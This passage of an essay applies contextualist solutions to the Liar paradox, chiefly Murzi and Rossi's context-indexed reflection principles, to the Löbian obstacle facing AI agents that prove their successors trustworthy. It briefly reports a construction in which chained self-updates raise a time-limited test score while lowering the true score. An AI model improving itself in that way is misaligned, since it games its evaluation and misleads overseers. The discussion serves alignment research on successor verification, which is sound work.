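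Rudnicki agrees about where the shift happens but explains it differently. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats a context as the set of possibilities that the participants in a conversation have not yet ruled out, and each assertion they accept removes some. Glanzberg objected that such a context can only shrink, so once the participants accept that L expresses no true proposition, no possibilities remain in which it does. Rudnicki proposes that when they notice the clash, they undo the last step and restore the possibilities it removed, while remembering that L was defective. They can then accept L as true without any hierarchy of contexts.

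This may well describe how people talk about the Liar, but it is not much help to an agent that reasons by proof. The agent cannot undo a theorem, because a correct proof from its axioms remains correct. Salience is no easier to apply to such an agent. A designer could program the agent to change context whenever it proves something about what a sentence expresses, but this would be another stipulation, and Gauker could ask again why the conclusions in the new context should be true.

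Gaifman has a better answer for the cases his theory covers. The parent's entry about entry 1 gets a value because it lies outside the loop, which we can check by tracing which entries depend on which. But a parent's trust in its successor rarely depends on such loops. For example, the claim that 2 and 6 is a good setting for the registers does not refer to itself, yet the parent cannot prove that its successor's proofs of such claims are reliable.

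### What an agent needs from the theory

No one designed these theories for agents that build successors, but a theory used for that purpose should keep classical logic, the ordinary logic of Peano arithmetic and ZFC. A parent agent relies on this logic when it checks its successor's program. For instance, if it considers one case where the successor acts and another where it waits, it assumes that one of the two must hold.

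Parsons and Glanzberg meet this requirement, and Simmons aims to revise logic as little as possible. Rossi (2023) points out in *Bicontextualism* a drawback of the growing range of propositions, which is that even a harmless claim such as "everything is self-identical" is not about absolutely everything. In Burge's theory, a sentence and its negation can both fail to be trueᵢ, although one of them will be trueₖ. Barwise and Etchemendy make every proposition true or false, but Gaifman argues that they do so with an unusual kind of negation, on which a Liar proposition and its negation are both false.

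Gaifman's own procedure gives up some classical reasoning. Suppose entry 4 in the log is "Entry 4 is true or entry 4 is not true." This is a theorem of classical logic, but both halves refer back to entry 4, so the procedure assigns the entry GAP. Gaifman describes a variant with different standard rules that assigns T to all such sentences.

The designer also needs rules that a machine can follow. Gaifman's procedure meets this need best, at least for finite networks. Sujata Ghosh, Löwe and Saraf describe it as a fundamental way of understanding logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements. They also note that values pass only from a defining statement to whatever it defines, which prevents the procedure from handling some networks properly.

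Endless chains cause a more serious problem. Suppose each agent in an endless chain writes, "What my successor writes is true." The standard rules give none of these statements a value, because each statement's value depends on the next one's. The closed-loop rule does not apply either, because no statement leads back to an earlier one. Gaifman's last-resort rule then assigns GAP to every statement that still has no value. If an outside observer writes that the first agent's statement is not true, the observer's statement also receives GAP, because its value depends on the first agent's statement having one. More sophisticated versions of the procedure avoid some of these failures, but Gaifman expects that sufficiently rich languages will always have some.

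The other theories leave more to human judgment. Under Burge's guidelines, an interpreter chooses subscripts that leave as few sentences as possible without a truth value, and treats two speakers alike unless there is a reason not to. Gaifman complains that the interpreter must then still decide at which level to evaluate each statement, and Burge gives no rule for that. In Barwise and Etchemendy's theory, the interpreter has considerable freedom to choose the situation that a statement is about, and the choice can change whether the statement is true. Simmons's theory of singularities is formal, but an agent would need to work out the exceptions for each use of "true".

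For the Löbian obstacle, the most important feature of a theory of truth is whether it assigns contexts to theories as well as to sentences. The obstacle concerns what a theory T can prove, and a proof of a sentence is also a proof of every copy of it. If T cannot prove □A → A, repeating the sentence in a different context does not help. Putting subscripts on "true" does not help either, because the word does not occur in □A → A. A context shift can affect the obstacle only if the agent's axioms change with the context.

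Murzi and Rossi reformulate the Parsons–Glanzberg theory to provide for this. They assign each context c its own theory, S_c, which uses classical logic and whose proofs a computer can check. One context *extends* another if it makes available every proposition that the other does, and everything provable in the smaller context remains provable in the larger one. This version best suits a rule about successors, because a designer can treat S_c as the theory in which an agent reasons and c as its context index. The reformulation does not depend on Glanzberg's account of salience.

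Sagi (2016) argues in *Contextualism, Relativism and the Liar* that in both Glanzberg's and Simmons's theories, a Liar sentence uttered in one fixed context can receive different verdicts when people assess it from different contexts. A parent agent that uses either theory and stores a successor's statement should therefore also store the context in which the successor made it. If the parent judges the statement, it should record the context from which it did so along with the verdict.

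Contexts can branch. In one of Murzi and Rossi's examples, c₂ and c₃ both extend c₁, and c₄ extends c₂, but neither c₃ nor c₄ extends the other. The theory for c₄ contains the principles about truth for c₁, c₂ and c₄, while the theory for c₃ contains only those for c₁ and c₃. They do not assume that some further context extends both c₃ and c₄. If one machine reasons in c₃ and another in c₄, they might therefore have no shared context in which to combine their results, unless the designer supplies one.

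## How a context shift becomes a rule for trusting proofs

If each context has its own theory, an agent needs a rule for moving from one theory to another. Murzi and Rossi get such a rule by linking the Liar to Löb's theorem. They wrote about language and did not discuss agents, so the applications to parents and successors below are not theirs.

### Theories with a context index

Every context extends itself. A context c′ *strictly* extends c if it has all the propositions available in c and some more. True_c(⌜A⌝) means that A expresses a true proposition in c.

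Murzi and Rossi begin with a version of their theories S_c that has four principles:

- CTS: if A expresses the proposition p in c, then A holds if and only if p is true.
- UN: A expresses at most one proposition in c.
- NEC: if S_c proves A, then S_c proves True_c(⌜A⌝).
- EXT: if S_c proves A and c′ extends c, then S_c′ proves A.

CTS is the truth schema with an exemption for sentences that express nothing in c. CTS and UN supply an axiom for each sentence A, while NEC is a rule of proof. S_c contains CTS and UN for c and for every context that c extends. EXT holds because the theory for a larger context includes the theories for the contexts it extends.

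Under a further principle, C-DER, a theorem of S_c can mention only contexts that c extends. S_c therefore proves nothing about what is true in a strictly larger context.

### The Liar with its contexts marked

Let L be the Liar for c, so that S_c proves L ↔ ¬True_c(⌜L⌝). The earlier argument about L then runs as follows, with its contexts and principles marked:

1. Suppose that L expresses a proposition q in c.
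2. If q is true, then L holds, by CTS. So q is not true, by the definition of L.
3. If q is not true, then L does not hold, by CTS. So L expresses a true proposition in c, which by UN is q.
4. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so L expresses no proposition in c.
5. ¬True_c(⌜L⌝), from line 4 by logic.
6. L, from line 5 by the definition of L.
7. True_c(⌜L⌝), from line 6 by NEC.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 6 use only CTS, UN, the definition of L and classical logic, all of which Murzi and Rossi want to keep. They therefore reject NEC and place the context shift between lines 6 and 7. Their replacement rule is:

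**C-NEC:** if S_c proves A, then S_c′ proves True_c′(⌜A⌝), for some context c′ that strictly extends c.

Line 7 becomes True_c′(⌜L⌝), a theorem of S_c′. By EXT, S_c′ also proves line 5, but there is no contradiction, because line 5 is about c and the new line 7 is about c′.

On this solution, S_c proves L and also proves that L expresses no proposition in c. Murzi and Rossi grant that this may seem counterintuitive, but reply that the larger context compensates, because there we can show that L expresses a true proposition in that context. A designer should therefore not assume that every theorem of S_c is true in c.

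In a published reply, *Paradox and context shift*, Mankowitz (2022) disputes where the context shifts. Murzi and Rossi had argued against an earlier shift by assuming that any line after the shift would be about c′. Mankowitz points out that the context in which we infer a line need not be the context the line mentions. We could prove line 4 in S_c, use EXT to repeat it in S_c′, and derive lines 5 and 6 there, and all of these lines would still be about c. Mankowitz concludes that arguments about timing do not settle where the shift occurs.

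A designer still has a practical reason to prefer Murzi and Rossi's choice. If the shift comes after line 4, then S_c′ proves L, and the last step needs a rule that lets a reasoner in c′ say that L expresses a proposition in c′. Someone could then try to use the same rule to run the Liar argument for c′. Mankowitz blocks this by supposing that line 4 always forces a further shift, whatever the speaker intends. That may be a reasonable claim about conversation, but a proof checker would need a definition of which lines force a shift. C-NEC ties the shift to one rule, and a proof checker can easily recognize when that rule is used.

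### From a rule to a reflection principle

Gauker's objection was that we have no reason to expect L to express a true proposition in the larger context. Murzi and Rossi find a reason in arithmetic. Someone who accepts a theory T seems committed to its soundness, but can express this commitment only in a stronger theory, such as T plus a reflection principle for T. They treat the move from c to c′ in the same way. Let □_c A be the claim, in the language of arithmetic, that S_c proves A. Their reflection principle is:

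**C-REF:** S_c′ proves □_c A → True_c′(⌜A⌝), for some context c′ that strictly extends c.

They take c′ to be just like c except that its theory contains every instance of C-REF for S_c. C-NEC then follows in five steps:

1. Suppose that S_c proves A.
2. Then S_c proves □_c A, by the first derivability condition.
3. So S_c′ proves □_c A, by EXT.
4. S_c′ proves □_c A → True_c′(⌜A⌝), by C-REF.
5. So S_c′ proves True_c′(⌜A⌝).

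C-REF is much more useful to an agent than C-NEC. C-NEC applies only after S_c has proved A, which is like a parent using a proof that its successor has already sent back. C-REF is a conditional that S_c′ can use before anyone knows whether S_c proves A. A parent needs a conditional like this when it decides whether to build a successor.

C-REF is about truth in c′, but CTS lets us remove the word "true". In S_c′, we can reason as follows:

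1. Suppose □_c A.
2. By C-REF, A expresses some true proposition p in c′.
3. By CTS for c′, A holds if and only if p is true.
4. So A holds.

Therefore S_c′ proves □_c A → A for each sentence A, which is an ordinary reflection principle for S_c. Murzi and Rossi do not write out this derivation, but it uses only their principles. If a parent reasons in S_c′ and its successor reasons in S_c, the parent can prove that if S_c proves that 3 and 5 is a good setting for the registers, then 3 and 5 is a good setting. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the parent proves the conditional in S_c′, while the conditional is about provability in S_c.

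The parent in the register task needs a single claim about every a and b, but C-REF provides a separate conditional for each sentence. The parent can close this gap by taking A to be 0 = 1. S_c′ then proves that S_c is consistent, which is enough for claims about the registers. Consistency is not enough for a claim such as "someone will press the button after step n," so the designer would need a stronger form of C-REF that covers all n in one statement.

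### How much Löb's theorem explains

Murzi and Rossi conclude from Löb's theorem that we can call a sentence proved in context c true only in a strictly larger context. They take this to explain why NEC fails. But Löb's theorem restricts the conditional □A → A, whereas NEC is a rule about sentences the theory has already proved. A theory can follow such a rule without proving the conditional. For example, we can add to Peano arithmetic a truth predicate that satisfies the truth schema only for sentences of arithmetic. The resulting theory is consistent, and whenever it proves a sentence of arithmetic, it also proves that the sentence is true.

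So the Liar derivation rules out NEC, while Löb's theorem alone does not. C-REF gives someone who already accepts S_c a good reason to use C-NEC. This answers part of Gauker's objection, but the case against calling L true in c still depends on the contradiction between lines 5 and 7.

Glanzberg has a different objection to explaining the shift by reflection principles. As Mankowitz reports, he thinks the Liar leads us to notice that our theory is inadequate and to modify it, which is more than accepting that it was correct. Mankowitz replies that it may be hard to tell which kind of reflection accompanies the shift. The difference matters less for an agent, because a parent that wants to rely on its successor's proofs has to accept the successor's theory either way.

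That acceptance can be a mistake. Glanzberg's example is the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth, which is consistent but becomes inconsistent if we add a sufficiently general reflection principle for it. This happens because the theory proves, of each number separately, that it has a certain property, but also proves that some number lacks the property. Murzi and Rossi reply that this is a defect in a theory of truth anyway, so the example does not show that reflection principles and contexts can be separated. It does show why a designer needs to start with a sound theory. If S_c proves something false, C-REF makes S_c′ prove that the falsehood is true.

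### The variant C-REF* and the principle RED

C-REF moves the truth claim into the larger context along with the proof. An objector might say that a reflection principle for S_c should instead be about truth in c. Murzi and Rossi call this variant:

**C-REF\*:** S_c′ proves □_c A → True_c(⌜A⌝), where c′ strictly extends c.

The variant brings back the Liar. S_c proves L, so S_c′ proves □_c L, and C-REF* gives True_c(⌜L⌝). But S_c also proves ¬True_c(⌜L⌝), in line 5 of the Liar derivation, and by EXT, S_c′ proves it too, so S_c′ is inconsistent. The objector concludes that a proper reflection principle leads to paradox even with a change of context.

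To show that C-REF* is the wrong principle, Murzi and Rossi use a principle they call reducibility:

**RED:** if S_c′ proves A, c′ extends c, and c extends every context mentioned in A, then S_c proves A.

EXT carries theorems up to larger contexts, and RED carries some of them back down. C-REF* gives the formula □_c A → True_c(⌜A⌝). If A mentions no context larger than c, neither does this formula, so RED makes it a theorem of S_c. By CTS, S_c then proves □_c A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. C-REF* would therefore make S_c inconsistent, because S_c would prove every sentence that mentions no larger context. Murzi and Rossi reject C-REF* for this reason. RED does not apply directly to C-REF, because True_c′(⌜A⌝) mentions the larger context c′.

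However, RED does apply to what C-REF implies. Neither Murzi and Rossi nor Mankowitz's reply makes the following argument. Take the false sentence 3 × 5 = 12:

1. S_c′ proves □_c(3 × 5 = 12) → 3 × 5 = 12, by C-REF and CTS for c′.
2. This conditional mentions no context larger than c.
3. So S_c proves the same conditional, by RED.
4. So S_c proves 3 × 5 = 12, by Löb's theorem.
5. S_c also proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so S_c is inconsistent.

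Each step fits the definitions. Line 1 requires that S_c′ contain CTS for c′, and Murzi and Rossi include the principles for each context in that context's theory. Line 2 depends on which contexts the conditional mentions. They count only the indices on quantifiers over propositions and on the relation "expresses", and the conditional has neither. If we also count the index on □_c, the step still holds, because that index refers to c, and c extends itself. Line 4 requires a provability predicate for S_c that meets the derivability conditions, and they assume that there is one.

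The argument works for any context c that has a larger context c′ with C-REF, so no consistent system of this kind can have both RED and C-REF. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the same result more quickly. S_c′ proves that S_c is consistent. Because this claim mentions no larger context, RED would make S_c prove it too.

Murzi and Rossi say that RED follows immediately from C-DER and the purpose of the indices. But C-DER only limits which contexts a theorem of S_c can mention. It does not imply that S_c proves every sentence within those limits that a larger theory proves. RED would be safe if S_c and S_c′ differed only in their CTS and UN axioms. Those axioms never require any sentence to express a proposition in c′, so we could read a proof in S_c′ as if no sentence expressed one there, and the larger context would add no new theorems about the smaller one. This no longer holds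 with C-REF, which is supposed to make S_c′ stronger, because some of the theorems it adds are in plain arithmetic and carry no index.

### Keeping the rule without RED

The simplest repair is to drop RED. A designer could instead keep RED only for proofs that use no reflection principle, but this restricted version could not be used to refute C-REF*, which is itself a reflection principle.

Without RED, the Liar still refutes C-REF*, because the derivation of True_c(⌜L⌝) and ¬True_c(⌜L⌝) in S_c′ uses only C-REF*, EXT, the first derivability condition and the proof of L. But the objector already knew about this contradiction and took it as evidence against the whole approach. Murzi and Rossi wanted to show that C-REF* is wrong for a reason independent of the Liar, and without RED their argument from Löb's theorem does not show this.

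A better reply to the objector does rely on the Liar. The proof of lines 1 to 6 uses neither NEC nor a reflection principle, so anyone who accepts S_c already accepts both L and the claim that L expresses no true proposition in c. Both are theorems of S_c, so accepting S_c cannot commit anyone to the view that all its theorems are true in c. C-REF avoids the conflict because it is not about truth in c.

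For the registers, it makes no difference which version is right, because C-REF* also implies □_c A → A, by CTS for c. The two versions differ on sentences like L, but a parent doesn't need such sentences to know whether a setting is good.

Dropping RED leaves a consistent system, at least for a simple series of contexts c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. Suppose a sentence expresses a proposition in a context exactly when every context it mentions is earlier, and the proposition is true exactly when the sentence is. In c₀, then, only sentences that mention no context express propositions. CTS and UN hold on this interpretation. The Liar for c₁ mentions c₁, so it expresses no proposition in c₁. This makes the sentence true, so it expresses a true proposition in c₂. Every theorem of the theory for c₁ is true and mentions no context later than c₁, so it expresses a true proposition in c₂, as C-REF requires.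 The same holds at each later step. Since all the axioms are true on this interpretation, no theory in the series proves a contradiction.

This interpretation resembles Tarski's own hierarchy of languages, and it is strict. Even "It is true in c₁ that 2 × 6 = 12", which is not paradoxical, expresses nothing in c₁. Rossi describes a less strict construction by Glanzberg, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It starts with an empty list of sentences that are true in c. The first step adds plain facts such as 2 × 6 = 12, the next adds sentences that call those facts true in c, and the process continues until no step adds anything new. The Liar for c never gets onto the list, so the Liar is not true in c. The list for c′ then starts with everything that holds when the first list is complete, including the Liar, so the Liar is true in c′.

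Glanzberg's construction shows that a context shift can make sense of the Liar without a contradiction, but it does not by itself give an agent a theory to reason in, since no program can list all the truths of arithmetic. The difference between the full set of truths and what a program can list may also help explain why RED looks plausible. If S_c contained every truth that mentions only contexts c extends, a larger context could add no further such truths, and RED would hold. But Murzi and Rossi require theories whose proofs a computer can check, so S_c always leaves out some of these truths, and S_c′ can prove some of the missing ones.

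### Whether ordinary sentences need a shift

C-NEC treats all theorems alike, so even after proving 0 = 0, a reasoner has to move to a larger context to call it true. Mankowitz objects that this is hard to believe of ordinary sentences, even if we accept it for paradoxical ones. Murzi and Rossi had anticipated this objection in a footnote and were sympathetic to letting harmless sentences be true in the context in which someone proves them.

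They develop this idea in a chapter of Nicolai and Stern's collection *Modes of Truth* (2021). In their account, moving from a sentence to the claim that it is true changes the context only if the sentence is paradoxical, and moving back from "A is true in c" to A never changes it. Disagreement about ordinary sentences therefore works as usual. For example, if Lois said yesterday that grass is red and everything she said yesterday is untrue, we can conclude that grass is not red without changing context.

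This is a more natural account of how people use "true", but an agent that adopted it could easily think it justifies more trust in proofs than it does. Once the agent has proved 2 × 6 = 12, it can call the sentence true in the same context. But it cannot trust, in that context, whatever its theory proves about multiplication, because Löb's theorem applies to ordinary sentences as well as paradoxical ones. The agent still needs a larger context to accept such theorems before seeing their proofs.

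## What happens when an agent and its successors use the rule

Suppose a designer sets up four contexts, numbered 0 to 3, with theories S₀ to S₃. Each theory after S₀ contains C-REF for the one before it. An agent in context 3 faces the register task, in which 2 and 6 is a good setting and 3 and 5 is a serious mistake. The agent wants to build a successor to do the task.

### A chain that starts in context 3

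The parent gives its successor the theory S₂. The parent can prove from the successor's code that the successor acts only on proofs in S₂. C-REF lets the parent prove that S₂ is consistent, so it knows that S₂ will never prove that 3 and 5 is a good setting, and it approves the successor.

The successor may then build another agent instead of setting the registers itself. The parent doesn't need to examine that agent. Building it is an action, so the successor first needs a proof in S₂ that the new agent will never write a bad setting. If this claim were false, we could show that with a finite calculation by running the new agent until it wrote the bad setting. A consistent theory that can carry out every finite calculation never proves a false claim of this type. The parent's proof that S₂ is consistent therefore rules out bad settings written by the successor or by any agent it builds.

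In the same way, the successor in context 2 can approve an agent in context 1, which can approve one in context 0. The agent in context 0 can still find 2 and 6 and check them. But S₀ contains no reflection principle, so the agent cannot approve another that will act on proofs it has not seen, and the chain ends after three successors.

A parent can extend the chain a little by passing on what it has proved. If S₁ proves a sentence B that S₀ does not, an agent in context 1 can give its successor the theory S₀ plus B. If this theory proves A, then S₀ proves B → A. B → A holds by the reflection principle for S₀, and since B holds, so does A. If B states that S₀ is consistent, the successor can approve one more agent, which uses S₀. A stronger B allows more agents, but the parent fixes their number when it chooses B.

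### Infinite context indices

Logicians have studied the same hierarchy without contexts, as a sequence of theories T, T + 1, T + 2 and so on, where each theory after the first adds a reflection principle for the one before. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed adding one consistency statement after another. Solomon Feferman later did the same with reflection principles.

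The process can continue past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω. The theory T + ω combines all the theories T + n, and T + ω + 1 adds a reflection principle for T + ω. Murzi and Rossi mention that reflection extends in this way, but they do not assume that some context extends all the contexts in an infinite series. A designer who wants a context for T + ω therefore has to add one.

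A parent that uses T + ω can approve a successor that uses T + n, for any particular n, because T + ω contains T + (n + 1). If it picks T + 1,000,000, the chain of successors can continue for another million agents and then stops. A parent that uses T + ω + 1 can first approve a successor that uses T + ω, which then has to pick a number. A parent that uses T + ω + ω picks a successor that uses T + ω + n, for some n. After n more steps the chain reaches T + ω, where an agent picks a second number. Larger ordinals allow more such choices, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain always ends.

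A parent that uses T + ω cannot leave the choice of n to its successor. To do so, it would have to prove the single statement "for every n, T + n is consistent." Any proof in T + ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T + n. The statement therefore implies that T + ω is consistent, which T + ω cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Infinite indices also carry a risk. To state a reflection principle for T + ω, the designer needs a program that lists the axioms of T + ω, and many different programs list them. Suppose one lists the usual axioms but adds 0 = 1 if it ever finds a counterexample to some claim about all numbers. If the claim is true, the program lists exactly the right axioms, but the statement that these axioms are consistent implies the claim. Turing used a trick of this kind to show that every true claim of this type has a proof at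 level ω + 1, under a suitable description of the levels. Walsh explains that the consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof, because the description already encodes the answer. Feferman extended the result to every truth of arithmetic, but finding the right descriptions is harder than identifying the truths.

Before approving a successor, a parent should therefore check that its index is a smaller ordinal and also check the program that lists the axioms. If the claim hidden in the program is false, the successor's theory contains 0 = 1.

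A designer might try to avoid ordinals altogether. The definition of a context permits an endless series in which each context strictly extends the next, because Murzi and Rossi require only that extension be a partial order. The difficulty is finding theories for such a series. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018), Pakhomov and Walsh considered theories that extend a basic theory of numbers and sets of numbers. They call such a theory sound in a strong sense if everything it proves of the form "for every set of numbers, …" is true. They proved that no endless chain of these theories exists in which each is sound in this sense and proves that the next one is too. The short proof, which *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) also presents, runs roughly as follows:

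1. Suppose that there is such a chain, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on.
2. It is then true that an endless series starts from U₁ in which each theory proves the next one sound. Because U₀ is sound, we can add this statement to U₀ without causing a contradiction.
3. U₀ also proves that U₁ is sound. The enlarged theory therefore proves that there is an endless chain of the kind we supposed.
4. Since the enlarged theory is consistent, the supposition in line 1 is consistent with the basic theory.
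5. We have derived the consistency of the supposition from the supposition itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is possible only if the supposition contradicts the basic theory.

Endless chains do exist for some weaker kinds of soundness, as Walsh reports, but moving to ever smaller contexts does not by itself produce one.

### Larger contexts come later

In the Liar argument, the larger context comes later, and C-REF lets someone reasoning there endorse what was proved in the smaller, earlier one. A parent has to endorse a reasoner that comes after it, so the parent needs the larger context. The register chain worked only because the designer assigned the contexts backward, giving the largest one to the first agent. Murzi and Rossi do not discuss this mismatch, since speakers do not have to approve later speakers in advance, and their account does not explain why a context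 would shrink over time.

Suppose the designer instead follows the order of the Liar argument, so that a parent in context 0 builds a successor in context 1. The parent would need S₀ to prove □₁A → A for each sentence A. Then we can reason as follows:

1. S₀ proves □₁A → A, by assumption.
2. S₀ proves □₀A → □₁A, because S₁ contains all the axioms of S₀.
3. So S₀ proves □₀A → A.
4. So S₀ proves A, by Löb's theorem.

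If A is the claim that 3 × 5 = 12, then S₀ is inconsistent. Trusting a stronger successor is at least as hard as trusting an equal one, because the stronger successor can prove everything the equal one can.

A successor can use a weaker theory without being less capable than its parent. The agent in context 2, for example, may run on a faster machine and search for proofs more cleverly. But Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder version of the tiling problem, in which a system builds a successor more intelligent than itself. A rule that weakens the theory at each step is not well suited to that version.

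The loss can also affect ordinary mathematics. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let C-REF take the stronger form that covers all numbers in one statement. An agent in context 1 can then prove Goodstein's theorem, that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because S₀ proves that each instance has a proof. Its successor in context 0 cannot prove the theorem. The agent could give its successor the theorem as an extra axiom, but any theory the agent can prove sound will still be weaker than its own.

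### Goals that do not mention truth

The claim that 2 and 6 is a good setting is about a sum and a product. The parent needs to get from "S₂ proves that this setting is good" to "this setting is good," and neither statement contains the word "true." The parent uses C-REF to infer from the first statement that the claim is true, then uses CTS to infer the claim itself.

In this task, approval depends entirely on the reflection principle, as we can see by removing one half of the theory at a time. If a designer deletes everything about propositions and truth and adds □ₙA → A directly to each Sₙ₊₁, every approval in the register chain still works. If the designer instead keeps the contexts, CTS, UN and C-NEC but deletes C-REF, the larger contexts prove nothing new about arithmetic. This is because any one proof calls only finitely many sentences true, and we can replace each of these claims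 with the sentence itself. The parent can then no longer prove that S₂ is consistent, so it approves no successor.

A stronger theory of truth would let an agent prove new theorems about numbers. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic a truth predicate that obeys Tarski's rules, such as the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. We also allow induction for the simplest formulas that contain the predicate. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) cites a result by Kotlarski that describes the new theorems in terms of ω rounds of reflection. An agent that adds this truth predicate thus reaches T + ω, which it could also reach by adding reflection principles.

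Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considered a truth predicate as a remedy for a related problem. Suppose an agent may act once it has proved A, and it proves "either A holds, or my theory proves A." A seemingly must hold in both cases, but the agent cannot infer this. Adding a truth predicate for the agent's original theory lets the agent make the inference for that theory. But the agent now reasons in an enlarged theory, and the same gap appears for proofs that use the new predicate. Weaver argues that a predicate like Kripke's, which applies to some sentences containing the word "true", would not help either, because Löb's theorem covers the enlarged theory however we construct it.

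Self-reference can also enter through a successor's behavior. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. For any procedure that approves or rejects updates, the paper constructs a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then outputs 0 if the procedure approves it and 1 if not. In the register task, such a program would write 3 and 5 if the parent approves it and 2 and 6 if the parent rejects it. The result is about what programs can decide and does not use Löb's theorem, but it shows that a problem of self-reference can arise without any claim about truth. The program responds to the approval itself, so attaching a context index to the approval would not change the outcome.

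Some designers give up on proving that a successor is sound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification, and settles for approximate trust over a limited horizon. This approach has a drawback too. In one construction in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, each update in a chain raises the score on a time-limited test but lowers the true score.

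### Löb's theorem as a premise

Murzi and Rossi write that the failure of the Liar argument is "ultimately a consequence of Löb's Theorem." They do not claim to have found a way around the theorem, and their explanation would fail if there were one.

Other work on truth also requires less than a parent needs. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) accepts that a theory cannot prove its own soundness, and requires only that the theory be consistent with its own reflection principles. This is a useful check on a candidate for S₀, because if S₀ fails it, adding those principles to form the next theory produces a contradiction. If S₀ passes, a designer can consistently add the principles, but passing does not let an agent that still reasons in S₀ use them.

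### What a later self gains

The rule works well when an agent relies on its own earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent in context 0 spends a month proving A and then, to save space, stores only A and a note that S₀ proves it. If the agent later reasons in context 1, C-REF lets it infer A from the note, whereas in context 0 it would have to find the proof again.

However, the agent cannot use the rule to justify moving from context 0 to context 1, because in context 0 it cannot prove that its later reasoning will be sound. Once it is in context 1, it can prove that its earlier reasoning was sound. The designer could program the agent to move on a schedule. Someone who believes that S₀ is sound has good reason to accept the whole schedule, but the agent would be relying on the designer's judgment.

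Another advantage is that every stored result carries its context index. A proof checker in context 2 can accept a result with index 1 without a full proof but require one for a result with index 2. Without the indices, an agent could easily confuse □₁A → A, which it may use in context 2, with □₂A → A, which would let it prove that 3 × 5 = 12.

### From which context should a parent judge its successor?

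Sagi distinguishes the context in which someone makes a statement from the context in which someone assesses it. When someone utters the Liar, calling it either "true" or "not true" in the speaker's context leads to a contradiction, so the utterance is defective. Someone in a later context, with resources the first lacks, can correctly judge the same utterance to be not true. Sagi treats these verdicts as conflicting, because calling the utterance defective meant rejecting "not true" as well as "true".

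Sagi argues that the later speaker can reach a new verdict on the Liar without repeating it, because only the context of assessment has to change. In the usual telling, the speaker repeats the Liar word for word, which makes it look as if a new use of the sentence explains the new verdict. The speaker could instead say "the sentence written at 16:35 is not true" and reach the same conclusion.

When a parent asks whether everything its successor proves is true, it is also making an assessment, and the designer has to choose the context for that assessment. The successor's own context is a poor choice because S₂ proves the Liar for context 2, which is not true in context 2, so even a flawless successor would fail the assessment. A context larger than both agents' would permit a fuller judgment, but the parent does not reason there. That leaves the parent's own context, which works only if it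 strictly extends the successor's.

Whether a setting of the registers is good does not depend on the context. "3 × 5 = 12" is false in every context. The contexts differ in whether an agent there can prove that its successor will never conclude something false like this. Sagi's argument is about truth values, whereas the Löbian obstacle is about proofs, so assessing the successor from a different context does not give the parent the proof it lacks.

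The distinction does show how an approval can go out of date. Suppose a parent in context 3 approves a successor in context 2, and the successor later moves to context 4. The parent's proof covered only S₂, not what the successor proves in context 4. An approval should therefore specify the largest context the successor may use, and the parent should check that the successor's code enforces this limit.

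Adding more labels does not settle whether the Liar itself is true. Sagi considers a version of the Liar that mentions both its context of use and its context of assessment, and finds that the same reasoning produces conflicting verdicts. Sagi leaves open whether making truth relative to an assessor is a good solution to the paradox. An agent that sets registers can avoid the question by acting only on sentences that do not mention contexts.

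### Results on the five tests

With C-REF, the parent proves that its successor's theory is sound for the relevant claims, which is the strictest kind of trust. C-REF does not allow endless tiling, because each successor uses a weaker theory and the chain is finite.

It also fails the test of approving its own program. An exact copy of an agent in context 3 would also reason in context 3, and S₃ cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore has to move its proof search down to context 2 even if it only wants a faster multiplication routine. The problem is worse in Fallenstein and Soares's model, where keeping the same program for another time step counts as choosing a successor. An agent that starts in context 3 could justify running for only three time steps.

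The rule works better for moving from individual instances to the general claim. C-REF is enough for claims that a finite calculation could refute. If S₀ proves that every instance of such a claim has a proof in S₀, an agent in context 1 can accept the general claim. Claims like Goodstein's theorem require the stronger form of the principle. In either case, the agent accepts the general claim one context above the instances, so an agent in the largest available context cannot take this step for its own theory.

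The rule passes the test on outside provers. C-REF refers to a theory, not to whoever uses it, so an agent in context 3 accepts a report from a server in context 2 on the same terms as one from a successor in context 2. But if the server also reasons in context 3, the agent has to ask for the proof, as it would with a successor in that context, so it still cannot treat a machine that runs the agent's own theory as an extension of its own reasoning.

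To test the rule for procrastination, suppose agents in contexts 3, 2, 1 and 0 face the button in turn, and the last agent keeps using S₀ from then on. The agent in context 1 knows that its successor will either press the button or have a proof in S₀ that a later agent will. By C-REF, such a proof would be correct, so the agent in context 1 concludes that someone will press the button later, and it waits. The agents in contexts 3 and 2 wait for similar reasons. The agent in context 0 has no reflection principle that would let it trust its later selves, so it presses the button. The rule passes the test, and every agent that waited was right to expect a later press. But the wait grows with the starting index. If the first agent had started in context 1,000,000, nobody would have pressed the button for a million steps.

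## Applying contexts to knowledge and belief

The parent's argument about the registers does not contain the word "true", so indexing that word could not repair it. But the argument depends on what the successor concludes, and the parent could describe this as what the successor knows or believes. Several philosophers have assigned levels or contexts to knowledge and belief because these notions also lead to paradoxes. They wrote about people and about players in games, so the applications to parents and successors below are not theirs.

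### The Knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the Knower paradox in 1960. Let Know(A) be the claim that some agent knows the sentence A, where A appears by its Gödel number. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to Know(¬D), so D amounts to "the agent knows that this sentence is false." De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out the original derivation, which needs three assumptions:

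- E: if the agent knows ¬D, then ¬D holds.
- The agent knows E.
- If ¬D is derivable from E and the agent knows E, then the agent knows ¬D.

The contradiction follows in six steps:

1. D → Know(¬D), by the definition of D.
2. Know(¬D) → ¬D, which is E.
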